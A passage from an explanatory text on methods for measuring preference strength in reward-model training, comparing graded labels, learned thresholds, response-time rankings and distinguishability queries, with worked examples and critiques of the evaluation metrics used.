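- A margin loss subtracts 1, 2 or 3 from the score gap before applying σ. A "much better" pair then needs a gap of 3 to reach the loss that a gap of 0 would otherwise have.
- A scaled loss multiplies the usual loss by 1, 2 or 3, as if the developer had collected the stronger labels several times.
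- Soft labels treat each phrase as a choice probability. If "much better" means 95% and a weaker phrase means 75%, the best-fitting gaps are 2.94 and 1.10, so the developer has chosen the spacing by hand.

The scaled loss can correct for counting every label equally. If 60% of labellers call A slightly better and 40% call B much better, binary labels give a gap of 0.41 in A's favour. With weights of 1 and 3, the gap becomes 0.69 in B's favour. But this result depends on the developer's decision to count one "much better" label as much as three "slightly better" labels.

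Wang and colleagues compared the margin and scaled losses on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using the RewardBench benchmark. The scaled loss raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%, while the margin loss left it at 91.5%. Using preference strength in the scaled loss therefore helped the model rank responses correctly, but this test does not show whether the gaps between its scores became more accurate.

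Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn the boundaries between phrases from the data. In their main model,

P(labeller calls A at least k levels better than B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − tₖ),

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". With thresholds of 0.5, 2 and 4, a gap of 3 gives a 92% chance that a labeller calls A at least slightly better, a 73% chance of at least "better" and a 27% chance of "much better".

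The higher thresholds provide information about large gaps, where binary choices provide little. Under the Bradley–Terry model, gaps of 5 and 7 give choice probabilities of 99.3% and 99.9%, which are hard to tell apart. With a "much better" threshold of 4, labellers would use that label 73% of the time for a gap of 5 and 95% of the time for a gap of 7.

This formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with the score gap as the ability and the threshold as the difficulty. It therefore predicts that a larger gap raises the log-odds of crossing every threshold by the same amount. Testing this on individual pairs would take many labels per pair. If the prediction holds, graded labels add interval information.

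Strength ratings can also help to match units between prompts. Suppose labellers judge tax advice less consistently than recipes but use "much better" for the same difference in value in both. A developer could then estimate a separate noise level for each subject and express both sets of gaps in the same unit. But labellers might call a recipe "much better" relative to other recipes, and the phrase would then stand for a different amount of value in each subject. The model of Afsharrad and colleagues uses the same thresholds and noise for every prompt.

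The unit still depends partly on training settings. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model can place every gap between the right thresholds, multiplying all gaps and thresholds by a larger constant always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. The same is true of separated binary labels. They prevent this by penalising large thresholds, so the strength of the penalty affects the size of the gaps.

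They compared their method with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, using three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version with thresholds symmetric around zero had the best overall score in seven of the 12 comparisons. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact strength label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Models trained with the simpler losses, with thresholds fitted afterwards, came within one level at most 48.7% of the time.

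Those comparison methods were weak. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about 55% of pairs have an overall label of equal or slightly better, so always predicting "equal" would be within one level of the label more often than any of them. The learned thresholds also outperform that constant guess, which is better evidence that the model captures some preference strength.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that, when the model ranks a pair wrongly, the average gap between its two scores is 87% smaller than that of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. This figure has the same weakness as the squared error in the payment study, because halving all of a model's scores would halve the average gap without changing any ranking. The number of wrongly ranked pairs, which does not depend on the unit, fell from 433 to 282.

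### Ranking comparisons by speed and agreement

Developers could also estimate preference strength from response times in data they already have, without asking extra questions. In a common model of decision-making, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, which takes less time when the options differ more in value. But people work at different speeds and long texts take longer to read, so the same response time may not indicate the same preference strength.

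ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, compares response times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one labeller. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster ones larger score gaps. The method uses only the order of the times, so it needs no formula for converting seconds into score gaps.

Suppose a labeller makes two choices, and the reward model gives the chosen responses leads of g₁ in the faster comparison and g₂ in the slower one. The training formula gives this ranking a probability of

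exp(g₁) / [exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1] × exp(g₂) / [exp(g₂) + 1].

The 1s represent a fixed reference with a gap of zero, which rewards the model for putting each chosen response ahead. If g₁ is 1.7 and g₂ is 0.5, the probability is 42%. If the gaps are swapped, it is 17%. The Bradley–Terry model would give the two choices a joint probability of 53% in both cases. When a group has only one comparison, ResponseRank is identical to the Bradley–Terry model.

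A group can contain comparisons from different prompts, so the rankings can show that the gap between two recipes is larger than the gap between two pieces of tax advice. Binary labels for separate prompts cannot show this unless the developer assumes that the noise is the same across prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the order of the gaps determines an interval scale if the times reliably reflect that order and the responses are varied enough. In a finite dataset, the exact spacing still depends on the exponential formula and on how the reward model generalises.

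They measure success by the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, which they call the Pearson Distance Correlation. If the true gaps are 1, 2 and 3, predictions of −2, 4 and 6 score 1, although one has the wrong sign and all are twice the true size. If the pairs share no responses, adding a constant to every predicted gap size also leaves the correlation unchanged, so predictions of 11, 12 and 13 would score 1 too.

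To test models trained on part of a real dataset, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest replacing the true gaps with those of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full dataset. This test would measure how well a model reproduces the Bradley–Terry spacing, which may be wrong.

In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy, depending on how the choices and times were generated. Its distance correlation was also higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 when choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, and 0.56 compared with 0.50 when choices and times came from the evidence-gathering model. Ranking all the times together, despite differences in speed between groups, reduced ResponseRank's correlations to 0.38 and 0.33. The grouping is therefore essential, and a developer has to know which judgements are comparable.

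Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four labels for each of about 10,000 pairs, and tested them on RewardBench 2.

| Signal used to rank comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 53.2% |
| Agreement between labellers | 55.6% |

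Response times did no better than random rankings, and the gain from stated strength was small enough to be due to chance. The recorded response times included writing justifications and answering other questions, and they depended much more on the length of the text than on how strongly labellers agreed. Times from a simpler task might be more informative.

Agreement gave the largest gain, letting ResponseRank match the Bradley–Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four labels instead of one, so ResponseRank used almost three times as many labels in total. Agreement also measures preference strength only indirectly. It is close to the choice frequency that Thurstone used, with additional weight for clear preferences, and it can be high when a difference is trivial but obvious.

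Agreement was less useful when Kaufmann and colleagues used it as the target probability in the Bradley–Terry loss. The score rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. ResponseRank's advantage may therefore come partly from the way its loss limits overfitting. Even random rankings improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs, from 70.9% to 72.2%, although they lowered the RewardBench 2 score.

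### Asking which pair is easier to judge

Another approach, used by Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) in *Comparing Comparisons*, is to show a labeller two pairs of behaviours and ask which pair is easier to tell apart. The labeller then chooses the better behaviour in that pair only. An earlier version of the paper, presented at a workshop in 2024, introduced this "distinguishability query".

If easier pairs always have larger utility gaps, each answer about which of two pairs is easier directly orders two utility differences. Theories of utility differences take this kind of ordering as their basic observation, and collecting it requires no repeated choices or link function. Answers about many varied pairs could therefore determine an interval scale. Comparing pairs from different prompts could also connect the units of those prompts.

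Feng and colleagues also developed a way to choose questions that are both informative and easy to answer. They report faster learning from less data, most clearly in classical control tasks, where a system has to weigh uncertain outcomes. The tests in *Comparing Comparisons* involve robots that learn to move or manipulate objects, so they do not show that the method works for written answers.

The assumption that an easier choice means a larger difference in value is doubtful. In He and Natenzon's moderate utility model, ease depends on the ratio of the utility gap to the difficulty of the comparison. Suppose one pair has a gap of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5, while another has a gap of 3 and a difficulty of 3. The ratios are 2 and 1, so the first pair should be easier to judge even though its gap is only a third as large.

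The same problem affects response times, because people may spot a spelling mistake faster than a dangerous dose. A developer might avoid it by asking labellers in which of two pairs it matters more to get the better response. The developer could then check the answers for consistency. For example, someone who says that B improves on A by more than D improves on C, and that E improves on B by more than F improves on D, should also say that E improves on A by more than F improves on C. Frequent violations would show that no scale of differences fits the labeller's judgements, however well a reward model predicts their choices.
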